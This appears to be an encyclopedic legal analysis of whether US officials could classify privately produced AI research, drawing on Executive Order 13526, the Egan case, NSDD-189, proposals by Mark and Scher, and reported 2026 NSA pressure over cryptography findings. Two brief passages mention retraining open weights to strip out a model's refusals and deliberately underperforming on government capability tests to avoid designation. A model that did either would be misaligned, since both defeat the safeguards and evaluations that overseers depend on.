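# Classifying AI Research Before Publication: Legal Authority and Constitutional Limits

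## What it means to classify research, and which law applies

Classification is an official decision that information must stay secret for national security, with penalties for disclosing it. In the United States, officials normally classify the government's own information, such as a war plan or the design of a missile that a contractor builds for the air force. A research classification scheme would extend this power to work that universities and companies do independently of the government. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe a scheme for artificial intelligence (AI) in which Congress would let certain agencies classify research produced outside government. Under this scheme, anyone who published the research would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information.

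In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods. The companies presented the decision as their own, made in close consultation with the government. Whether officials could have ordered the companies to withhold their methods if they had wanted to publish depends partly on what classification is and partly on where the power to impose it comes from.

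### What classification does to a document and to its readers

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classification. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, publishes the order and supervises the system. Only the President, the Vice President and specially empowered officials can classify information for the first time. They choose among three levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. They must be able to identify or describe that damage. The document must show the level, who classified it, a brief reason, and a date or event on which classification ends. With narrow exceptions, that date or event can be no more than 25 years away. The document must also show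 which portions are classified. Anyone who later copies or summarizes a classified portion must carry its marking over to the new document.

A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (granted them a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. Nobody may take the material off official premises without authorization, and the computers that store it must have special controls.

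These rules suit someone who joins the government and then learns its secrets. A physicist at a weapons laboratory accepts them before seeing anything secret, while a private author would become subject to them only after finishing the work. Applied literally, they would bar an author without a clearance from reading their own manuscript and make every draft, email and backup copy a security violation. The author never signed anything or received a secret from anyone, which is the main reason that classifying private research raises such different legal problems from classifying government files, even if both carry the same marking.

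The penalties also differ. The government can dismiss an employee who discloses classified information, or withdraw the employee's clearance, but it has much less power over outsiders. No comprehensive statute outlaws publishing classified information, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *CRS on Protecting National Security Information*, a mid-2000s comment on reporters who had published secrets. Congress has protected only some narrow categories, including communications intelligence and the identities of covert agents.

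The 2009 order also does not reach private work as such, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The main exception in American law is nuclear information. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that one category of it, Restricted Data, is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from its origin without any official's decision, and that private people can originate it.

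Scientists can also keep research secret without classification. Quist describes how Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, and other physicists began in 1940 to withhold their papers on nuclear fission, for fear that Germany would use them. The government's uranium committee had no interest in controlling information, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit. One of the unpublished papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property incorrectly and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. The episode is good evidence that withholding a paper can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the government has the legal power to require it, because nobody compelled Szilard to do anything.

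### How AI research gets out, and what anyone can call back

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model does well on a large body of examples. The learned numbers, called the model weights, make up a working model together with the architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine. Research on such systems leaves the laboratory in several forms, which differ in how much control the developer keeps.

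A paper conveys an idea in words and mathematics, and if it is withdrawn, readers still keep their copies and what they have understood. Code is just as easy to copy and more exact, since a reader can run it instead of working out the details. An open release publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine, and retrain it to remove the refusals its maker built in. The maker cannot shut down those copies.

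With remote access, by contrast, users send requests over the internet and the company's computers answer them. The weights stay with the company, so it can close the service at any time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day) that showed advanced cyber capabilities. Users kept the answers they had already received from the model.

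The last form is the test report, which describes what a model can do and how the testers found out. Once public, a report is as hard to take back as any other text, and readers may learn from a detailed one how to draw out the dangerous ability it describes.

Classification law recognizes that published information is hard to recall. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency head may reclassify information that the government has properly declassified and released, but only if officials can reasonably recover it "without bringing undue attention to the information". A folder that three historians have read in an archive might meet that condition, but a file that thousands of people have downloaded almost certainly would not. A leak does not automatically end classification, so a fact can remain legally classified after half a research field has read it. To keep the knowledge in papers, code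 and weights from spreading, the government therefore has to act before publication. Doing so would face the courts' long-standing suspicion of prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens.

### The order of legal authority

The Constitution is the highest source of American law, followed by statutes, which Congress passes, then presidential orders, then the rules that agencies such as the Commerce Department write. An official who wants to forbid something needs authority from a higher source. An agency rule must rest on a statute or on a power that the President holds and may delegate. A presidential order must rest on a statute or on a power that the Constitution gives the President directly. No statute, order, or rule can override the Constitution's guarantees, including the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and the right to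 due process of law.

The main presidential order on AI security, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), commands agencies but only invites companies to cooperate. President Trump signed it on 2 June, citing his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". It directs agencies, for instance, to develop classified tests of the cyber skills of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that makes and breaks codes, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The President can instruct the NSA director because the director works in the executive branch, unlike a developer such as Anthropic. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence or preclearance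 for publishing or releasing AI models, but it leaves alone whatever powers officials hold under other laws.

The law is somewhat unclear on whether Congress or the President has the final say over classification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), President Roosevelt cited a specific statute when he ordered the protection of information about military installations in 1940, while later presidents have cited their constitutional and statutory authority in general terms. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a dispute over a security clearance, the Supreme Court wrote that the President's authority over national security information "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". But the Court made this remark in passing, so it does not bind later courts, and in an earlier case the Court had suggested that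 Congress could set its own classification procedures. The Court has never directly decided how far Congress may constrain the President in this area. Both remarks also came from disputes about information the government already held, so they do not readily support a power to classify a manuscript by someone with no ties to the government.

Every scheme for classifying AI research has to answer who gave officials this power and whether the Constitution allows them to use it in this way. A scheme can pass on one question and fail on the other, as Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit of the 1990s shows. Mark and Scher recount that Bernstein had written an encryption algorithm as an academic project and wanted to publish it in a paper and as source code. Officials had clear authority to stop him, because the Arms Export Control Act let the President control exports of defence articles, and the list of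 those articles included cryptographic software. Bernstein argued that the licence requirement nonetheless violated the First Amendment because it kept him from teaching and publishing his own work. A federal district court agreed, but the case did not produce a precedent that binds other courts.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment is the largest obstacle to classifying research. With a licensing system for model releases, they expect more trouble from the limits on what agencies may do and how fast they can do it.

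### Four test items

Four examples will serve to try out each law. The details are invented, though two of the four stay close to events of 2026.

The training paper describes a way, found by researchers at a university, to train a language model to the same standard with a tenth of the computing power. The researchers used no federal money, none of them holds a security clearance, and one is a doctoral student from abroad. They plan to post the paper and its code online next week. Nothing in the paper concerns weapons, but a more efficient training method helps everyone who trains models, including a hostile military, whatever they want the models to do.

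In the open-weights case, a company plans to openly release the weights of a new model that can find and exploit flaws in computer networks with little human help. The company has not asked for the voluntary government review. The danger is much easier to identify than the training paper's, because the model already works as a tool for breaking into networks. However, the weights are a huge file of numbers that no human can read as an argument or an explanation, and it is debatable whether releasing them counts as speech.

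The encryption proof is unpublished and stored on a company's servers. The company's researchers produced it while testing an unreleased model, and no government employee took part. It shows that a widely used encryption scheme is weaker than previously believed. The proof is ordinary mathematics of the kind journals publish, and cryptographers would normally want to see it, since they come to trust a scheme when it survives attempts to break it. But it could also show a foreign intelligence service where to begin attacking the scheme.

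Anthropic and OpenAI were in much this position in December, although they stressed that their findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, but two days later *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing such accounts. Companies do sometimes publish discoveries of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described new attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, which presumably made the decision to publish easier.

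The test report is a government document that describes what federal testers found a company's unreleased model could do. Governments routinely classify their own reports, but classifying this one is less simple because much of the content comes from the company. The Congressional Research Service expects that developers who join the voluntary review may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to make it misbehave.

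Real reports of this sort have become scarce. In June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports* that the administration had told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) confirmed that the centre had stopped, and added that Congress had been asking why since August. The White House also finished its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

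None of this proves that anyone classified anything, because an agency can leave a report unpublished without classifying it. The difference matters when someone requests the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which presumes government records are open unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers properly classified information. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, had sued under the Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but that the administration then declined to produce key documents. The company whose model the government tested differs from an outside requester because it already knows most of what the report contains and may want to publish its own account.

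## The proposals to classify AI research

A proposal to classify private research has to specify which research it covers, who decides, when secrecy begins and how it ends, and what happens to people who disclose the research. Mark and Scher address all of these points, though some only in outline. The restrictions the NSA was reportedly considering in December 2026 are vaguer, but they concern research companies were already doing.

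### Classified research and licensed models

Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, pair classification with what they call approval regulation. A company would need a government licence to train a powerful model, release its weights or offer remote access to it. They borrow the idea from existing agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a new drug from the laboratory to the market, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permission to build a reactor and another to run it. Before starting development, an AI company would have to argue that its model will be safe.

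Licences would control what companies build and release, but anyone could still publish the methods. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, and they add classification to control the algorithmic advances. They present licensing and classification as examples of policies that could withstand a lawsuit, but do not say that lawmakers should prioritise them.

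Mark and Scher's scheme would cover "the scientific discoveries that necessarily advance model creation", which they do not define further. Read literally, that phrase includes the training paper and much ordinary machine-learning research, but not the encryption proof, which helps nobody build a model. In their recommendations, however, they advise lawmakers to avoid blanket bans and to focus on dangers that are direct, immediate and irreparable. Under that test, the training paper would probably not be covered, because any harm depends on what somebody later trains, while the encryption proof might be covered if the attack works on systems in use. A statute would have to choose between the broad definition, which suits the aim of slowing the spread of advanced AI, and the narrow one, which has a better chance in court.

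The scheme is hardly necessary for the other two test items. The company with the open-weights model would have to get a licence, and officials can already classify the test report because the government wrote it.

Different agencies would classify different forms of research. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt these agencies from the usual rulemaking steps. White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment normally takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. By then the methods described in the rule may be out of date. But public comment also lets researchers tell an agency that its definition covers harmless work, and when research is secret they may have no other chance to do so.

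Mark and Scher are less clear about when secrecy would begin. They write of agencies with authority to classify, which suggests that an official would decide what becomes secret. But they also cite the born-secret rule for nuclear information as precedent, and they say that researchers would release findings "when declassified by the government", as if everything in the field started out secret. If an official has to decide, the university researchers may post the training paper until someone in government learns of it and acts, so the government would need a way to see papers early, such as compulsory pre-publication review. If the method is born secret, the researchers hold classified information as soon as it works, perhaps without realizing it, and showing the results to the doctoral student from abroad could already be an offence.

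Mark and Scher would rely on the existing penalties, but they point out that a public trial can reveal further secrets, so officials often discipline leakers internally instead of prosecuting them. Officials cannot do this to a professor without a clearance, so the government would have to prosecute in open court or ask a judge to stop publication beforehand.

Mark and Scher suggest modelling declassification on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. That Act replaced the 1946 Act's test of whether releasing nuclear data would harm the country's defence with a test of whether release would create an "undue risk". The newer test lets officials accept a small danger for a large benefit. Officials later released data to promote civilian nuclear power and help verify arms treaties, and physicists could have worked out much of it themselves. A similar system for AI would need to work much faster, because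 a training method could become common knowledge among foreign laboratories while American researchers were still waiting for permission to discuss it. Mark and Scher set no deadline for review.

### A ban on research, and guarded laboratories

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. In November 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

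A prohibition applies to the research itself, while classification restricts only its disclosure. The physicists who designed the hydrogen bomb did classified research for years with the government's money and encouragement. Under MIRI's agreement, nobody could lawfully do the forbidden research, even in secret. The inventors of the training method would very likely have broken the law before they had anything to publish.

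Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more worried about Chinese spies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that American laboratories were failing to protect their weights and algorithmic secrets. He wanted research staff to hold security clearances and work in secure rooms like those where officials read intelligence reports, and he doubted that companies could achieve this level of security without the government. These measures would treat frontier weights much like state secrets, but they apply to the staff of a few laboratories. They would do little about the training paper, whose authors work at a university and want to share their method freely.

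### Encryption research in 2026

The Trump administration and the leading laboratories began private talks in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work.

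Reports differ on which laboratories paused AI cryptography research. According to *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from encryption-breaking mathematics, and The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. On 6 December VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied. The same day, two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request. According to the Reuters story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google's research nearly stopped in November and Anthropic's had been on hold since October, though only one of the two people gave the October date.

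Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, also dates OpenAI's pause to November, but writes that the order to stop came only in the week before his article. That is hard to reconcile with pauses in October and November at the agency's request, so the Reuters dates are more plausible.

The government first commented publicly on 2 December, in two notices described in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In one, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. These assessments could both be true if an attack works in principle but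 still costs too much to run. Investors reacted before the severity was clear, and Wheatley reports that bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the government's warning referred to their findings. They did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they were adding safeguards so that their commercial and internal models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

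The Reuters story appeared the next day and described three measures that the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit how far their commercial users could search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, which the two companies had just said they were already doing. The NSA would be the first to see any significant findings in code-breaking that used AI.

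These measures are narrower than Mark and Scher's scheme because they cover only one field, but they would apply earlier, since researchers would need clearance before starting work. Only cleared employees could have looked for the encryption proof, and the NSA would have seen it before anyone else outside the company. Seeing research first would not in itself give officials the power to forbid publication, but it would let them identify what they might want to forbid.

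The NSA had shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intended formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. It is therefore also unclear what the penalties would be and when secrecy would end. According to Geo News, the government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive government work, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One of the two people said that some cryptographers from other countries might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

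On a podcast that Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it. Two days later, Barrett reported that the NSA denied slowing AI and disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause. The agency's denial conflicts with three news reports, all based on unnamed sources. The NSA has not publicly ordered anyone to stop, and whether it could lawfully press companies to agree is a separate question.

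VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models before release, and he likens this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the government already does informally both things Mark and Scher propose, holding back some research and blocking some models, but without the published criteria or act of Congress that they would require.

### The case for secrecy

Mark and Scher want to keep dangerous methods away from malicious actors, and they suggest treating some AI research with the same sensitivity as research on weapons of mass destruction. A group that wants a nuclear bomb needs fissile material as well as knowledge of physics, and governments can guard the material. But better hardware and more efficient algorithms may eventually let people develop dangerous AI models on less specialized machines. The training paper would make this possible sooner. Governments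 have more reason to control the knowledge if they can't control the machines needed to use it.

Mark and Scher acknowledge that the same fact makes the knowledge harder to control. People can share AI research from a home computer and begin some development there too. Their example of a recent failure is Jack Teixeira, a vetted employee with access to government secrets, who pleaded guilty after Top Secret assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated in online chat rooms in 2023. A classification scheme for AI would require thousands of researchers who never chose classified work to keep secrets.

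VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials also feared China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A ban on publication does little to prevent theft, because spies can copy unpublished files. Clearances and secure storage help more. Pausing the research helps most, because it leaves no new discoveries to steal. This probably explains why the NSA would ask companies to stop the research rather than just keep it secret.

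Publication is also permanent. Mark and Scher contrast published research with troop movements, which change so often that an old report of them soon loses its value. Publishing an attack on encryption can also expose old messages. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) reports that the NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information. An adversary who has stored a diplomat's messages could read them once someone published a practical attack, even if the diplomat had since switched to better encryption. This is a good reason to withhold an attack for years, even if everyone repairs their systems sooner.

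### The case against

Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposes the reported restrictions. He argues that if researchers cannot look for weaknesses, consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed to attack. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts similarly argue that controls on research would harm national security.

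Castro supports his argument with two episodes in which the government tried to shape encryption for its own purposes. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt communications while government agencies held keys to decrypt them. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. In the second episode, the NSA secretly influenced the federal standard for a method of generating the random numbers on which cryptographic keys depend. The standards agency withdrew the method after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

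Neither episode involved an order to keep a researcher's discovery secret. They are better evidence against giving the NSA sole control of such discoveries than against delaying their publication. Because the agency breaks codes as well as making them, it may have reason to leave a flaw unfixed. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters in a remark Wheatley quotes that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". If the agency saw every important finding first, it would often know about a weakness before the people who depend on the encryption.

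Deciding what those people need to know is harder. A bank can replace a weak scheme without understanding the attack if someone tells it which scheme is weak and what to use instead. Anthropic and OpenAI took roughly this approach, urging everyone to move to newer standards without naming any affected algorithm. That may be enough for an organization that already planned to replace everything, but it is less useful to one that has to choose which systems to repair first. Cryptographers also need the methods to test the replacements against the best known attacks.

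That week, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement for the point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian said more bluntly that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

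One of the people who spoke to Reuters said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic stopped only one line of research. A clearance rule might hurt American AI companies more over time, because they employ experts from all over the world and would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for American staff.

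### How long a discovery stays secret

Much of this dispute depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. If two companies could do this at around the same time, a third probably could too, and one company's silence would not have protected anyone for long.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. The companies do not say that they found the same weakness, and they are withholding the exact dates, so one may have been well ahead of the other. They are also close competitors with models of similar strength, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a less advanced laboratory would find such a weakness. That laboratory would also have to think of looking for it and then obtain the computing power.

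Older cases do not settle the matter either. Germany missed the graphite result of 1940 only because its physicists got their own measurement wrong, and no government can count on its rivals making a similar mistake.

If the estimate of 90 days is about right, a discovery that depends mainly on having a strong enough model might stay exclusive for only that long. Defenders need longer. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to replace their own encryption and still expect to finish only in the first half of 2027, although their critical systems will be ready earlier. Most organizations have less expertise and will presumably take longer. Secrecy could protect them for a few months, but many would still be exposed when it ended.

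Even a short delay in publishing the training paper would have a different purpose, because there is nothing to repair in the meantime. Classification would only keep the method from people who don't yet have it. Those people include a hostile military, the intended target, but also every other American laboratory that could have used the method.

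## Classification by presidential order

An official who wanted to keep the training paper secret without going to Congress would start with Executive Order 13526, which is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) issued a notice on appeals under the order in August 2026, and its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* says that the order defines the rules for classification. The National Archives publishes the order's conditions for classifying information as President Obama signed them in 2009, with no amendments. Presidents and agencies have adjusted the system mainly through separate documents, such as lists of officials who may classify information.

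### The conditions

Only an authorized official may classify information. The information must belong to the government in one of several senses and concern a listed subject, and its disclosure must threaten damage that the official can identify or describe.

Obama named the first officials authorized to classify information on the day he signed the order. His list, in the White House's *Executive Order 13526- Original Classification Authority*, gave Top Secret authority to the national security adviser and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, among others. Agency heads can delegate this power in writing to named officials or positions. The Commerce Department, which houses the federal AI testing centre, has less authority than the intelligence agencies. Under its rule, published by GovInfo, only the Secretary of Commerce and specially chosen officials may classify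 information, up to the Secret level. A tester without this power who believes a finding should be classified has to protect it and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide.

The list of subjects covers nearly all AI research that might worry an official. It includes cryptology by name, which covers the encryption proof. It also includes the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security, which probably covers the model in the open-weights case. The training paper fits more loosely under scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

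The damage condition is harder to meet for the training paper than for the encryption proof. An official could name the messages that an attack on encryption would expose, but could only predict that a hostile military might use a cheaper training method to build something dangerous. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official must not classify the information. However, the order gives nobody a right to enforce that rule in court, so compliance depends on officials' restraint.

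A determined official could therefore argue that much AI research meets three of the four conditions. The remaining condition, that the information is the government's, is the main protection for private researchers.

### What the government controls

The order covers information that the government owns, information produced by or for it, and information "under the control of" the government. It does not define "control." An agency that wanted to classify a company's research would probably rely on the last category.

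On a broad reading, the government controls any information that it holds and can withhold from others. Control must mean something beyond ownership and production, or there would be no reason to include it. Officials can also classify information that outsiders wrote. The State Department, for example, may classify a letter that a foreign ministry sends to Washington in confidence, even though the ministry keeps a copy. By the same reasoning, a company's results would come under government control once an agency had them on file.

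On a narrow reading, control means a legal right to decide who sees the information, and possessing a copy isn't enough. The rule that implements the order, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines control as the authority of "the agency that originates information", or of its successor, to regulate access to it, and no agency originates a company's independent results. A CIA rule on access to records, also in the eCFR, similarly defines control as ownership or as authority under a federal statute or privilege. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the policy as protecting "government-held information", a looser phrase that fits either reading.

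President Carter's 1978 classification order barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless it revealed classified information that the researcher had received, or the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it. President Reagan left this provision out of his 1982 order, and President Obama did not restore it. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, kept much the same rule in its classification manual, with an exception for a company that asks for its own research to be classified. Supporters of the broad reading can argue that Reagan removed a real limit, and the department could rewrite its manual, but the rule is good evidence of how officials have understood their power.

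The narrow reading is more convincing, at least for the copy that the company keeps. An official who classifies a letter from a foreign ministry restricts what Americans with access to it may do, but the ministry can still publish its own copy. The broad reading is also circular if an official claims control over a manuscript because it is classified, since the official needed control to classify it.

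Sharing a result with an agency should therefore leave the company free to publish it, unless the company agreed otherwise. The June 2026 order on AI security supports this view. The Federal Register text requires confidentiality, nondisclosure and the protection of intellectual property when the government gets early access to a model, which suggests that the company keeps its rights during that access.

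The same rule applies to the encryption findings of 2026. The NSA can classify its own analysis of a weakness that Anthropic or OpenAI reported to it, but reading the companies' manuscripts does not make the copies on their servers classified. The companies do run a risk if they use what the NSA tells them in return. If the agency tells a researcher with a clearance how the attack would affect a secret military system, and the researcher adds this to the paper, that passage is classified.

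Work on a classified computer system is more likely to produce classified results. A model running on an intelligence agency's network may summarize secret reports, and its summaries are then as secret as the reports. Weights trained on those reports might also qualify for classification, because someone could extract the contents. But the computer's location alone doesn't meet any of the four conditions. An engineer who discovers an ordinary training trick on a classified system may have revealed nothing secret. The agency would probably still insist on reviewing the discovery before its release, and the engineer's contract or clearance agreement would probably require this.

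The government's claim over research is strongest under contract, because a contract can mean that the research is produced for the government. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs national security agencies to adapt commercial AI and, where ordinary commercial products are unsuitable, to use customized systems or build their own. A version of a model that a company customizes to search intercepted messages is produced for the government, but the company's general model, developed for millions of customers, does not become a government product just because the Pentagon buys access.

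The memorandum also invites willing companies to do joint security research with the agencies. The results would be harder to divide between the government and the company, because their scientists might develop an idea together. A company that wanted to publish its share would need the contract to settle ownership and publication rights before the work began.

### Basic and fundamental research

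Executive Order 13526 also forbids officials to classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". The ban covers much of the theory behind machine learning, such as a study of why large networks learn at all. It probably doesn't cover the encryption proof, which bears directly on whether the government can keep its messages secret. The training paper falls between these two cases because its method is useful for nearly everything an AI model can do, including military work, but general usefulness is a weak basis for calling research "clearly related" to national security.

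The university researchers hardly need this ban's protection, because they wrote the paper without government money and the government does not own or control it. The protection matters more to a scientist at a federal laboratory, whose work belongs to the government.

In September 1985, President Reagan gave university science further protection by signing National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive concerns fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. Unlike the ban on classifying basic research, the directive also covers applied work, so a university's more efficient training method could qualify even if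 its purpose is entirely practical.

NSDD-189 set a policy of leaving the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the funding agency is supposed to use classification. It should decide whether to classify the research before awarding the grant or contract, and periodically review its awards for possible classification. It may not impose other restrictions on unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for them. An agency that funds an unclassified machine-learning project therefore isn't supposed to demand, on national security grounds alone, that the professor withhold the results.

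The directive still appears to be in force. In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed in a letter that it would remain in effect while the administration reviewed its policy. No president has publicly withdrawn it since. But because it is a presidential policy, a president can replace it without asking Congress, and researchers normally cannot sue to enforce it.

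The directive's protection also has large gaps for AI. Congress can restrict research by statute, and the directive leaves existing statutory controls in place, including export controls and the controls on nuclear information (Restricted Data). Its rule on funding does not govern the training paper, because no federal agency paid for the work. The directive also offers little protection to a company that normally keeps its methods secret. If such a company decides to publish a discovery, its lawyers could argue that the work has become fundamental research, but a reader could just as easily call it proprietary work that the company chose to release.

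If a federal grant had paid for the training method, the directive would apply, but the research could still be classified. The agency could review the grant halfway through and conclude that the research now met the conditions of Executive Order 13526. The researchers might reply that they had not produced the paper for the agency, because a grant supports their own project, while a contract buys something for the government. The order slightly weakens that argument by including grantees among the people who may originate information that needs classification. The terms of the grant would probably determine the outcome.

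### Egan and the President's own power

A presidential order limits classification to government information, so a president could try to remove that limit. The legality of the new order would then depend on whether the Constitution gives the President power over secrets that the government neither owns nor holds. Government lawyers would almost certainly cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, in which the Supreme Court in 1988 described the President's authority over national security information as independent of Congress.

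Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The Navy denied him the security clearance his job required, citing criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them, and a past drinking problem. He then lost his job and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the Board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

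Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone will protect secrets, and that an outside board is badly placed to second-guess that prediction. He derived the President's authority from the role of commander in chief. In the sentence lawyers quote most often, he described an authority to classify and control access to "information bearing on national security". Taken alone, this phrase is not limited to information the government owns, and it could cover the encryption proof.

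However, the same sentence is also about whether a person is trustworthy enough to hold a position in the executive branch that gives access to such information. Egan wanted such access. The researchers who wrote the encryption proof already have access to their own work, and they are not asking the government for a job or secret information. The Court's reasoning about predicting an employee's behaviour does not explain why the President should decide whether they may publish.

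Blackmun also acknowledged a role for Congress, writing that courts are traditionally reluctant to intrude on the executive in national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The case decided only what the Board could review under the civil service laws.

*Egan* therefore strongly supports letting the President decide who sees the government's own secrets, including a secret analysis of an AI model, but only weakly supports classifying a private paper. A president who widened the order would also have trouble enforcing it, because its sanctions, such as reprimands and suspension without pay, would have little effect on a mathematician with no ties to the government.

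### What is already secret about AI

The Trump administration has used its power over government information to make parts of AI policy secret. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, provides for classified tests of AI models' cyber skills, which also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and others before deciding.

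A developer may be unable to tell from public documents whether its model is covered. Under the order, it can ask the government, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm HSF Kramer noted in late June that the government had not yet published the definitions and standards for the review. The voluntary release framework that followed in August also remained unpublished.

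Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for a company to train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if it wants to avoid the designation. It also makes it harder for an enemy to learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons do not apply equally to the threshold. A company can hardly prepare for a review if it doesn't know what level of ability triggers one. While the review is voluntary, the company mainly risks confusion and delay. If officials later made the review compulsory, the secret threshold would raise much more serious problems of fair notice.

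In NSPM-11, signed three days after the order, President Trump promised a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within 90 days. He also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels". White House officials would review the methods before any publication. The memorandum directs agencies, so its classified parts do not in themselves impose duties on companies. They could still affect companies indirectly, because agencies would follow the classified guidance when buying AI systems and writing contracts.

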